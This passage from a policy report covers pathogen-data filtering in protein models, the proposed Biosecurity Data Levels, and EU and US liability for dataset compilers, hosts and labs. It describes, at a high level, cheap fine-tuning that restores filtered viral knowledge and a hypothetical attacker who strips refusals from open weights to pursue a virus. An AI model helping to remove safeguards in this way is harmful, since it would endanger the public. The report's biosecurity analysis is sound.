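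EvolutionaryScale made a similar choice for ESM3, a family of protein models. It offered access to some of the models through its own service, but released the weights of a small one, ESM3-open, with 1.4 billion parameters. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company removed virus-related data, some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and anything closely resembling the targeted proteins. It removed 10.6 million sequences, less than half a percent of the total. The company expected the filter to work because earlier research had found that protein models do best on proteins with many similar examples in their training data.

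EvolutionaryScale also trained an unfiltered version of the model for comparison. It had both models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then measured how well the rankings correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On viral proteins, the filter cut the score from 0.28 to 0.17, about the level of a simple table of common amino acid substitutions. On other proteins, the score barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. But the filtered model was still nearly as good as the unfiltered one at predicting the shapes of viral proteins.

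Other developers have deliberately trained models on viral data. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model for studying viruses, rates the risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the model's training data infect humans. This argument is reasonable for a model trained mostly on viruses that infect microbes, but it also shows that each developer decides alone what to exclude.

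### Filtering ESM-2 at five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues published the most thorough test of such filters in October 2026. They trained new models with the ESM-2 design, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on versions of UniRef50 with different sets of proteins removed. Each broader filter removed everything the narrower ones did.

| Filter | Entries removed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
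| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team also defined two narrower groups, pathogens on government control lists and influenza A, which it used only for testing. It trained 23 models, including the unfiltered versions. It used only the two broadest filters for the largest model size because training is expensive.

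In the main test, the researchers hid one amino acid at a time and measured the probability the model gave to the right one. They reported the average of −ln *p*, so a rise of *d* in that average multiplies the typical probability by e<sup>−*d*</sup>. For models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the average on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest by 0.161, which lowered the typical probability by about 10% and 15%. On proteins from other organisms, the typical probability changed by less than 1%.

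The narrowest filter removed about one entry in 900 and had almost two thirds of the effect of the broadest. If the data itself were restricted, a narrow restriction would therefore inconvenience far fewer biologists than a broad one and could keep much of the benefit. But the broadest filter's advantage grew with model size.

Filtering mattered more for larger models. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.196. When the team had removed all viruses from the training data, the gain was only 0.071, or about 36% as much (with a margin of error from 13% to 60%). On other proteins, both models improved by nearly the same amount. This trend is encouraging because Anthropic's and OpenAI's results left some doubt about whether filters still work on large models, although the largest model here is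 small by language-model standards.

The effect varied widely between viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the measured loss in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without any viruses. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviruses best, which left the most room for decline. In some other families, the effect on mutation predictions was close to zero or too uncertain to measure. ESM-2 is weak on viruses compared with other protein models. The team trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

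None of the tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to translate a change in these scores into a change in biological risk.

### Undoing the filter with public data

The team then trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins it had removed, after which these models performed as well as the unfiltered ones. This took between $47 and $79 of computing time for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. If the cost kept rising roughly in proportion to size, reversing the filter on a model as big as the largest ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, would cost a few thousand dollars, which might stop a hobbyist but not a criminal group or a government.

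Two earlier studies of open biological models also raised doubts about relying on data filtering alone: *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) and *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson).

The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences. This could be the largest expense for a language model, as O'Brien and colleagues argued. It is much smaller for a protein model because most of the relevant data is already public and sorted by organism. However, the same labels that make the filter easy to build also help people find the data it removed.

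When a lab filters its own copy of UniProt, the data it removes stays in the public database. Anyone with the model's weights can still download that data, so filtering protects an open model only as long as the data is hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that controlling access to either the models or the data may be necessary.

There is some experimental support for controlling data. Removing only certain virus families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter models lowered performance mainly on those families. The models evidently relied on examples from each family and could not make up for missing ones with examples from others. If that holds for newer models, restricting access to data on a dangerous family would limit what a model could learn about it.

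### The Biosecurity Data Levels

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. At a 50th anniversary meeting in 2025, more than 100 researchers called for limits on data to prevent uses of AI such as developing biological weapons. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) followed up by proposing narrow restrictions that governments and funders would regularly reassess, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. A companion paper by an overlapping group, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the details.

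Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say the researchers endorsed data controls in general. There is less evidence that the researchers supported the framework's specific levels.

The argument for acting on data is that data is the scarcest ingredient. Computing power and code are widely available, but measuring what a virus does takes a laboratory, money and skill. The framework sorts pathogen data into five levels according to what a model could learn from it.

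| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access rule | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
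| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use | A secure computing environment, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Pre-screening | The same environment with stricter identity checks |

The viruses excluded from Evo 2's training data would mostly fall into BDL-1, the least strict of the restricted levels. The top levels mainly cover functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that link changes in a virus to changes in what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such data is especially important because a genome alone reveals little about how a virus behaves in a living body.

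They admit that this assumption could be wrong. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if future models can learn the dangerous properties that way, the levels would need revision. They present the examples in each level as hypotheses, and experiments like the one on ESM-2 are a good way to test them.

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment, run it there without downloading the data, and take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power than these environments usually have. The environment would also block the release of raw weights for models trained on the most hazardous data.

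The framework applies only to newly created data, which is realistic because people all over the world have copies of GenBank and UniProt. But the viral proteins used to reverse the ESM-2 filter would stay public, so the same $80 attack would still work. The restrictions could keep future models from learning information that no public dataset yet contains.

They wouldn't apply to the virology paper either, or at least not to its prose. If the study also produced a large new table of measurements on a human virus, that table might belong in BDL-3, but the paper describing the method could still appear in an open journal and end up in Common Crawl.

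### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules specific enough for a scientist to apply without much judgement, for example by naming virus families and amounts of data.

The scientist leading a project would choose a level before collecting any data. An institutional or regional committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. This is a sensible change from earlier US policies on risky research, which covered only grant recipients.

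This puts most of the work on the people who create the data. Each new dataset would arrive with a level attached, so database curators would not have to search millions of entries for hazards, but they would still have to act on the level. GenBank would need to reject restricted data or build a separate section for it, and either would depart from its tradition of unconditional access.

The proposal keeps final authority away from the NIH because the agency funds much of the research it would be judging. The NIH's record with human genetic data is another reason for caution. Its committees can take months to answer a request, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposal therefore includes fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. If Congress moved too slowly, however, Bloomfield and colleagues would accept temporary rules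 from the NIH.

Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposal, which specifies who would review a classification and who would hear an appeal but has little detail on penalties. The proposal also depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since a laboratory elsewhere could publish the same measurements openly.

### The case for keeping pathogen data open

Public-health researchers need much of the data that the framework would restrict. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes a version of ESM-2 trained on data about how quickly past Covid-19 variants had spread and how well they evaded antibodies, to predict how new ones would behave. BDL-3 and BDL-4 cover these properties. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, BioNTech and InstaDeep used an earlier ESM model to flag all 16 Covid-19 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated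 them.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, examines what would have happened in early 2020 if the controls had been in place. Data on a new virus is most valuable at the start of an outbreak, when the case for restricting it may also look strongest.

The framework would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but this exception could come too late. Scientists published the first genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. An exception that waited for such a declaration would have delayed vaccine designers by almost three weeks. A plain genome would probably count as BDL-1, so the designers could have applied for access, but somebody would have had to process many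 applications within hours.

The exception would also weaken security after an outbreak ends, because data published during the outbreak stays public. The restrictions would therefore be weakest for viruses that have already caused a pandemic. The exception is probably still right, because delaying publication during an outbreak would certainly do harm, while misuse is only possible.

Another difficulty is deciding what belongs in each level. Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, talked to Lawfare about the challenge of classifying data by the capabilities it could give a model instead of by pathogen. Predicting what a future model might learn from a table of measurements is much harder than checking a list of pathogens. In their paper, Bloomfield and Pannu criticise existing US rules for requiring scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated",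 yet they define the restricted levels with the same phrase. They leave the Board to turn these definitions into objective rules, which may be the hardest part of the project.

Restrictions could also spread beyond the few datasets that justify them. Pannu said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that the aim is to restrict only the most dangerous functional data and keep the rest of science open. But BDL-1 covers new sequences from every virus that infects a eukaryote, including viruses of crops and insects. That category is very broad for a proposal described as narrow, even if the controls on it are mild. Dropping BDL-1 would answer much of the objection from open science and give up little, since so many viral sequences are already public.

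International cooperation might also suffer. RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026) warns that the trust needed to share sequence data quickly is already breaking down as rival countries decide who shares what with whom. If an American board restricted pathogen data, other governments might see that as a further reason to withhold their own. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that no country benefits from the spread of these capabilities, and cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for agreement on sharing data. But that project was about releasing data, and countries may find it harder to agree on whom to refuse.

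*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that when datasets are private or state-controlled, outsiders can't easily determine what a model trained on them can do. Anyone can check which viruses the developers of Evo 2 left out of its training data, but an inspector would need access to the data to check a model trained inside a secure environment.

Biologists were divided before the levels existed. Rosetta Commons' *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2025), from a community of protein-design laboratories, predicted that researchers would not agree on how best to reduce the risks. The options included limits on training data.

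One alternative is to leave the data open and control the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes stricter user checks for riskier tools. Biologists who only want to look up a sequence would be unaffected, and the checks would apply to models trained on existing data, which the data levels can't cover. The checks can't help once a developer has published a model's weights. The two approaches complement each other fairly well, since data controls can cover measurements that laboratories have yet to make.

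### Government interest in controlling access

When the *Science* article appeared, US policy focused mostly on using more scientific data for AI. In late 2025 the White House had announced the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI systems on large scientific datasets and speed up research. Axios contrasted the article's proposal with the administration's push to move fast. The two could be compatible, since a government that gathers data for AI also has to decide who may use it.

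Judd (2026) approaches access from industry's side in a later American proposal, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Judd calls for managed access to biological data, including data on pathogens, and argues that American data sits in separate, incompatible collections, which holds back both innovation and national security. Companies may be more willing to accept access rules if they get better-organised data in return, and Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar point about the benefits of standardising data.

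Britain's AI Security Institute has contributed evidence through the ESM-2 study, which its staff co-wrote. The study describes its findings as encouraging for controls on data, but it is not fully independent support for the Biosecurity Data Levels because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both.

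## What European and American law requires, and of whom

The Biosecurity Data Levels are only a proposal. Existing laws in Europe and the United States apply mainly to companies that train models, which must describe their training data and manage the risks of the finished model. People who compile data have almost no duties under these laws. Victims of an attack could still sue them, but the outcome is hard to predict because no court appears to have decided such a case.

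### What the EU AI Act asks of model providers

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under their own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates text usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations.

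A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For one of the Deep Ignorance models, that is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which is less than a quarter of the Commission's figure. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover the Deep Ignorance models, which come from the most careful public test of a hazard filter.

Providers of larger models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also publish a summary of their training data, as *Will the General Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models?* notes. The official form for this summary calls for the names of the large public datasets they used. Islam and Zaman found that developers rarely did this adequately, so the form should help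 dataset compilers learn who trained on their work.

The technical documentation must describe how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered its data. This is the closest the Act comes to making a provider disclose a hazard filter. But the provider must show this documentation to regulators only on request and doesn't have to publish it, and a provider with no hazard filter can comply by describing the cleaning it did.

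If a model's weights are public and its licence lets anyone use, modify and share it, the provider needs only the copyright policy and the public summary. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that this open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the possible large-scale harms of the most capable models.

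The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers of models above that threshold must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the company tested for how useful it would be to a bioweapons attacker, probably falls below the threshold. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would come to about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations even if every chip had run at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, close to its maximum in the usual number format. OpenAI can therefore use the open-source exemption unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, which it can do for models below the threshold.

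### What regulators can enforce in December 2026

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models and order a provider to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

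The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, though the ban does not cover the datasets used to train them.

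The AI Office has started to use its powers. On 24 August, it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

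### Filtering as one option in the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that just 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. The chapter requires signatories to assess at least four kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

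Signatories also promise "appropriate" safety measures. The chapter gives eight examples, the first of which is "filtering and cleaning training data". But it illustrates this with data that could teach a model to misreport its own reasoning, which is a matter of the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge of viruses. Elsewhere, the chapter lists reviewing training data as one possible way to gather information, for instance to look for tampering. A lab can therefore sign the Code and screen users' requests without ever filtering its corpus for hazards.

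That would be harder to justify for an open-weight model. The measures a lab chooses must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and suit the way it releases the model. Screening and refusal training offer little protection once the weights are public, so filtering is one of the few options left, though a determined attacker can undo much of that too.

If a lab can't reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level, the Code requires it to restrict or cancel the release. For a sufficiently dangerous model, this rule is stronger than any duty to filter.

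The Code could come to require filtering in practice, because signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least the state of the art. If several large labs showed that their filters worked on full-sized models, the AI Office could reasonably ask other labs why they don't filter. The published evidence doesn't yet show this, since OpenAI found no substantial benefit from its filtering and Moonshot's small improvement may have been due to chance.

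### Why the AI Act does not reach a compiler

An organisation that compiles a corpus but trains no model is not a provider under the AI Act, however many labs use the corpus. Common Crawl therefore has no duty under the Act to search its archive, summarise its contents or warn the labs that download it. The same is true of a host that only stores other people's datasets.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. The rule exempts suppliers who release their tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. The preamble only encourages them to document their work, for example with data sheets. The Act's separate rules on data quality for high-risk systems apply to the system's provider, and a recent amendment delayed them until at least December 2027.

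The rules apply unevenly to Hugging Face's releases. In July 2025 it released SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on about 11 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training took about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, enough to make Hugging Face a provider. It must therefore summarise the data it used for this small model, which has little effect on anyone else's training, but has no such duty for its FineWeb dataset, which other developers can use to train any number of models.

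### State laws in California and New York

American states have passed three laws that bear on the question.

| Law | Status | Who must comply | What it requires about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in California | A public summary of the datasets, including whether the developer cleaned or modified them and why |
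| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Nothing specific |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers, defined in much the same way as in SB 53 | Nothing specific |

AB 2013 is the only one of these laws that deals with datasets directly. A filter that removes documents about weapons clearly counts as a modification under the law, so a lab that used one should have to disclose that it did so and why. The law covers the developer of the finished system, not whoever compiled the dataset, and a lab that never filtered for hazards can just describe its other cleaning. The AI company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

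SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, including a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The plan doesn't have to include data filtering, but a developer that includes it must carry it out or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

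The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risk from information in a model's answers if people can already find much the same information somewhere other than an AI model. The virology paper is free to read on its journal's website, so a model that merely repeats its method would probably fall within this exception, but one that combined the paper with ten others and corrected the user's mistakes might not. The exception makes sense for a law about what AI adds to existing dangers, but it gives labs little reason to remove public papers from their training data.

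The RAISE Act is similar, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law applies to someone who only publishes a corpus.

### Federal policy and NIST's guidance

No U.S. federal statute requires a corpus compiler or a lab to search training data for hazardous biology or hacking material. Export controls can restrict the transfer of sensitive technical information, but they generally exempt anything already published, which would include the virology paper.

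The federal government has instead tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so California's laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. An earlier attempt to ban state AI regulation through a budget bill failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

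Some federal guidance divides up the work of preventing misuse. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, is written mainly for the companies that first develop a model. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, criticized the first version and asked NIST to include "the many actors in the value chain" rather than focus only on initial developers.

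The second draft added tasks for eight other groups, from cloud companies to the public. One entry covers platforms that distribute models and "datasets used to build foundation models". NIST suggests that these platforms watch for evidence of misuse, report it, and adopt terms of service that reduce the risk of it. Hugging Face already has terms and a way to report content, but its rules don't cover lawful hazardous knowledge.

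The draft has no entry for compilers. It has one for outside auditors, but their job is to evaluate models and how developers manage risk. None of the eight entries recommends that anyone search a shared corpus for hazardous content. This gap is surprising because the list is meant to cover the whole supply chain, although a compiler could voluntarily follow the general advice.

The guidance is also voluntary, and BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still described it that way in a March 2026 update. President Biden's executive order on AI had called for the guidance, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month the second draft came out.

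### The new European rules on defective products

The laws above aim to prevent harm, and regulators enforce them. Victims seeking compensation must rely on other rules. The most important change to these rules in Europe is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

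Under the Directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The Directive replaces a 1985 law and settles an old argument by counting software, including AI systems, as a product.

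The new rules apply only to products offered after 9 December, and the old law still applies to earlier ones. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the new rules do not cover them. If someone substantially modifies the model and offers the result after 9 December, that version counts as a new product, and the person who modified it is liable as its manufacturer.

EU countries also have to write the Directive into their own law. In autumn 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished, with drafts ready in twelve more. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the Directive itself to sue a private company.

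The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Businesses can't claim under it. If a model helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, a patient injured as a result could sue, but the hospital could not use these rules to recover its own losses.

### Is a dataset a product?

A text corpus is probably not a product under the Directive. The preamble excludes information and the content of digital files such as e-books, and a collection of web pages looks much more like an e-book than a computer program. The preamble also excludes digital files themselves, except those that control machines such as 3D printers.

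However, makers of defective components can also be liable, and the Directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into a product. A victim could argue that a training corpus is an intangible raw material for a model. The compiler could reply that a lab uses the corpus to adjust the model's weights but doesn't build it into the model the way a carmaker fits a brake, because the finished model can run without it. The Directive's exclusion of information also weighs against the victim. The compiler's argument is stronger, but no court has considered the point.

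Even if a corpus counted as a product, many compilers would escape liability because they give their work away non-commercially. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. The exemption is for software, so it doesn't literally cover a dataset, but a non-profit that gives a corpus away has probably not put it on the market anyway.

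A company is in a weaker position because a free product can still count as commercial. Hugging Face gives FineWeb away, but its business benefits when people use its platform. If a court treated a corpus as a component, FineWeb would be a more likely target than the Common Pile.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who have to prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*. Negligence claims therefore depend on each country's own law.

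### Negligence and the attacker's crime in American law

In the United States, victims would mostly rely on state tort law. To win a negligence case, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it. They must also show that the breach caused their injury, and that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

People who create a risk of physical harm usually owe a duty of care to those they endanger, but courts are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for a stranger's crime. A deliberate crime can break the legal connection between the defendant's carelessness and the injury, and lawyers then call the crime a superseding cause. A foreseeable crime often doesn't break that connection, particularly if the danger of that crime was what made the defendant's behaviour careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock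 on an apartment building may be liable to a tenant whom a burglar attacks.

Fertiliser is the closest comparison to dual-use text. Bombers attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 with explosives made from ordinary fertiliser ingredients. The owner of the World Trade Center and victims of the Oklahoma City attack sued the manufacturers. Federal appeals courts ruled against both, holding that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent the bombings and that the bombers' crimes were superseding causes.

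Two cases about publishers' liability for the contents of books are also relevant. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. Compilers of web text have no such intention, and the First Amendment would give them a strong defence if they published lawful, accurate science.

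If a court found a duty, it would have to decide whether leaving out a filter was careless. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, a precaution is reasonable if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If a filter removes only part of the danger, *P* should be the amount by which the filter lowers the probability.

The Deep Ignorance filter took about 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $8,700 at $3 an hour. Counting only that expense, the filter would be worth using if it lowered the chance of an attack causing $10 billion of harm by more than about one in a million. But the burden, *B*, should also include the loss to vaccine researchers from having a less knowledgeable model. Nobody has measured how much any filter lowers the chance of an attack, and expert witnesses could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand.

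A compiler has only a partial defence in pointing out that hardly anyone else filters for hazards either. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though most tugs at the time had none.

### A hypothetical lawsuit

Suppose a company uses a hosting platform to publish an open corpus that contains the virology paper. A lab trains a model on the corpus, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and publishes the weights. An attacker removes the refusals by fine-tuning, uses the model to get the paper's method working, and releases a virus that makes people ill. The attacker has no money, so the victims sue the company, the platform and the lab in Europe and the United States.

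Victims must first prove that the model made a difference, since the attacker might have managed with the paper alone. Records of the attacker's conversations with the model could settle this. If the records show that the model found mistakes that had stopped the attacker for months, the victims have a good argument. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) identifies causation as a potential hurdle under the new Directive when software only prompts a person to do something harmful.

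#### The claim against the compiler

The victims' claim against the compiler is likely to fail in both Europe and the United States. In Europe the victims would have to persuade a court that the corpus was a component of the model and that the compiler supplied it commercially. They could sue under national negligence law instead, but would have to show that the compiler had a duty to search for lawful scientific papers, which the AI Act doesn't impose.

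In the United States, the compiler would rely on the fertiliser and mushroom cases. Its strongest argument may be about causation, because the lab could have collected the same paper from PubMed Central or with its own crawler, and the model might have learned the method from a review article. The victims would have to show that the attack would probably not have happened if this compiler had removed its copy.

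Technical evidence could help a little. An expert could try Quirke and colleagues' tracing technique on the lab's model and the compiler's corpus. But evidence that a paper in the corpus strongly influenced the model's answers would not prove that the model needed that paper to produce them. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, add that models can produce harmful answers without having trained on any one problematic text.

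The compiler's terms of use would give it only limited protection. An "as is" clause can limit what the lab may claim from the compiler, but the victims never agreed to it. Under the new Directive, a contract can't remove a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

The victims would have a better case if someone had warned the compiler about the paper and it had done nothing, because a warning makes harm easier to foresee and removing one document takes almost no effort. But no court has decided whether a compiler has a duty to remove a lawful paper after such a warning.

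#### The claim against the host

Section 230 in the United States and the Digital Services Act in Europe give the platform the protections described earlier, because it hosts other people's uploads. American victims might try to avoid Section 230 by arguing that the platform's design is defective. The European Law Institute found that courts disagree about how broadly that argument applies, though the cases it reviewed mostly involve social media. A claim that the platform helped the attacker would probably fail. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting a terrorist group use services that were open to everyone.

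The host also stored the finished model, and no court has settled whether model weights count as someone else's information under Section 230 or are more like a machine that the platform supplied.

The victims' one limited option in Europe is to ask a distributor to name a manufacturer, importer or representative in the EU if they can't identify one themselves. Under the Directive, the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't answer properly within a month. This could matter for open-weight models from China or the United States, because the AI Act makes most foreign providers appoint a representative in the EU but exempts open-source models without systemic risk. The same liability rule applies to an online marketplace only if it lets consumers make contracts with sellers and leads them to believe the product comes from the platform itself or someone under its control. Hugging Face shows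 the uploader's name on every model's page, so it would have a good defence unless a court decided it was itself a distributor.

#### The claim against the lab

The victims' strongest claim is against the lab, but they could easily lose that one too. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under the new Directive. A lab that sells access to the model or uses it to attract customers would also struggle to argue that it released the weights outside any commercial activity. It could argue that a file of weights is only data until someone runs it with other software. The Directive mentions AI systems but not bare models, so this is an open question for the EU's Court of Justice.

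In Europe, the attacker's crime would not automatically protect the lab from liability. Under the Directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a product's security flaw. But it would be difficult to show that the model was defective. A kitchen knife is not defective because it can injure people, and the lab would argue that the same reasoning applies to a model with general scientific knowledge.

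The victims would reply that the public is entitled to expect a model not to help with biological weapons, and that refusals which an outsider can cheaply remove are not a real safeguard. The lab might answer that the attacker created the defect by fine-tuning the model after its release. That defence would be stronger if the lab had filtered its corpus and the attacker had to put the dangerous knowledge back than if the knowledge had been in the weights all along. Filtering could therefore help the lab in court even if it failed to stop the attack.

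The victims could also cite the AI Act. The law firm Freshfields argues that the Act's requirements on robustness and data quality should count when a court decides whether a product is defective. If the model had systemic risk and the lab had skipped the required tests, that failure could be powerful evidence. The lack of a filter would not in itself be a breach, because neither the Act nor the Code requires filtering. The victims also couldn't win just by showing that another lab had released a safer, filtered model.

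Victims may benefit most from access to evidence. Once they have a plausible case, a court can order the lab to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. From these, victims might learn whether the lab filtered its corpus, what the filter missed, and what its staff knew about the risk. If the lab refuses to disclose the documents, the court must presume that the model was defective unless the lab proves otherwise.

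In the United States the lab would argue that the attack was a superseding cause, as the fertiliser companies did. But labs now test their models for this kind of misuse and publish the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A lab that has studied the danger can hardly call it unforeseeable, although the tests are also good evidence that it took care. Labs might respond by testing less, which would be a bad outcome, but courts could reduce that incentive by treating a failure to test as careless too.

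American courts are becoming more willing to hear claims that software is defective. The European Law Institute describes a recent case in Los Angeles in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms, and another in which parents are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide. In these cases the injured person was using the product, whereas the concern with hazardous pretraining data is that someone will use the model to hurt other people deliberately.

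Section 230 is less likely to protect the lab than the host, since the model generates its own answers. Henderson and colleagues argue that immunity depends on technical design details, so a system that only quotes existing documents might be more likely to qualify than one that generates new instructions. They expect victims to face many obstacles besides Section 230, and they oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability.

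If the lab lost, it might try to recover some of the money from the compiler. The Directive allows this only if the compiler is also liable, which it probably isn't. In both Europe and America, the lab would also have to overcome terms like Common Crawl's, which leave users to check the data.

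## Arguments over which party should do the screening

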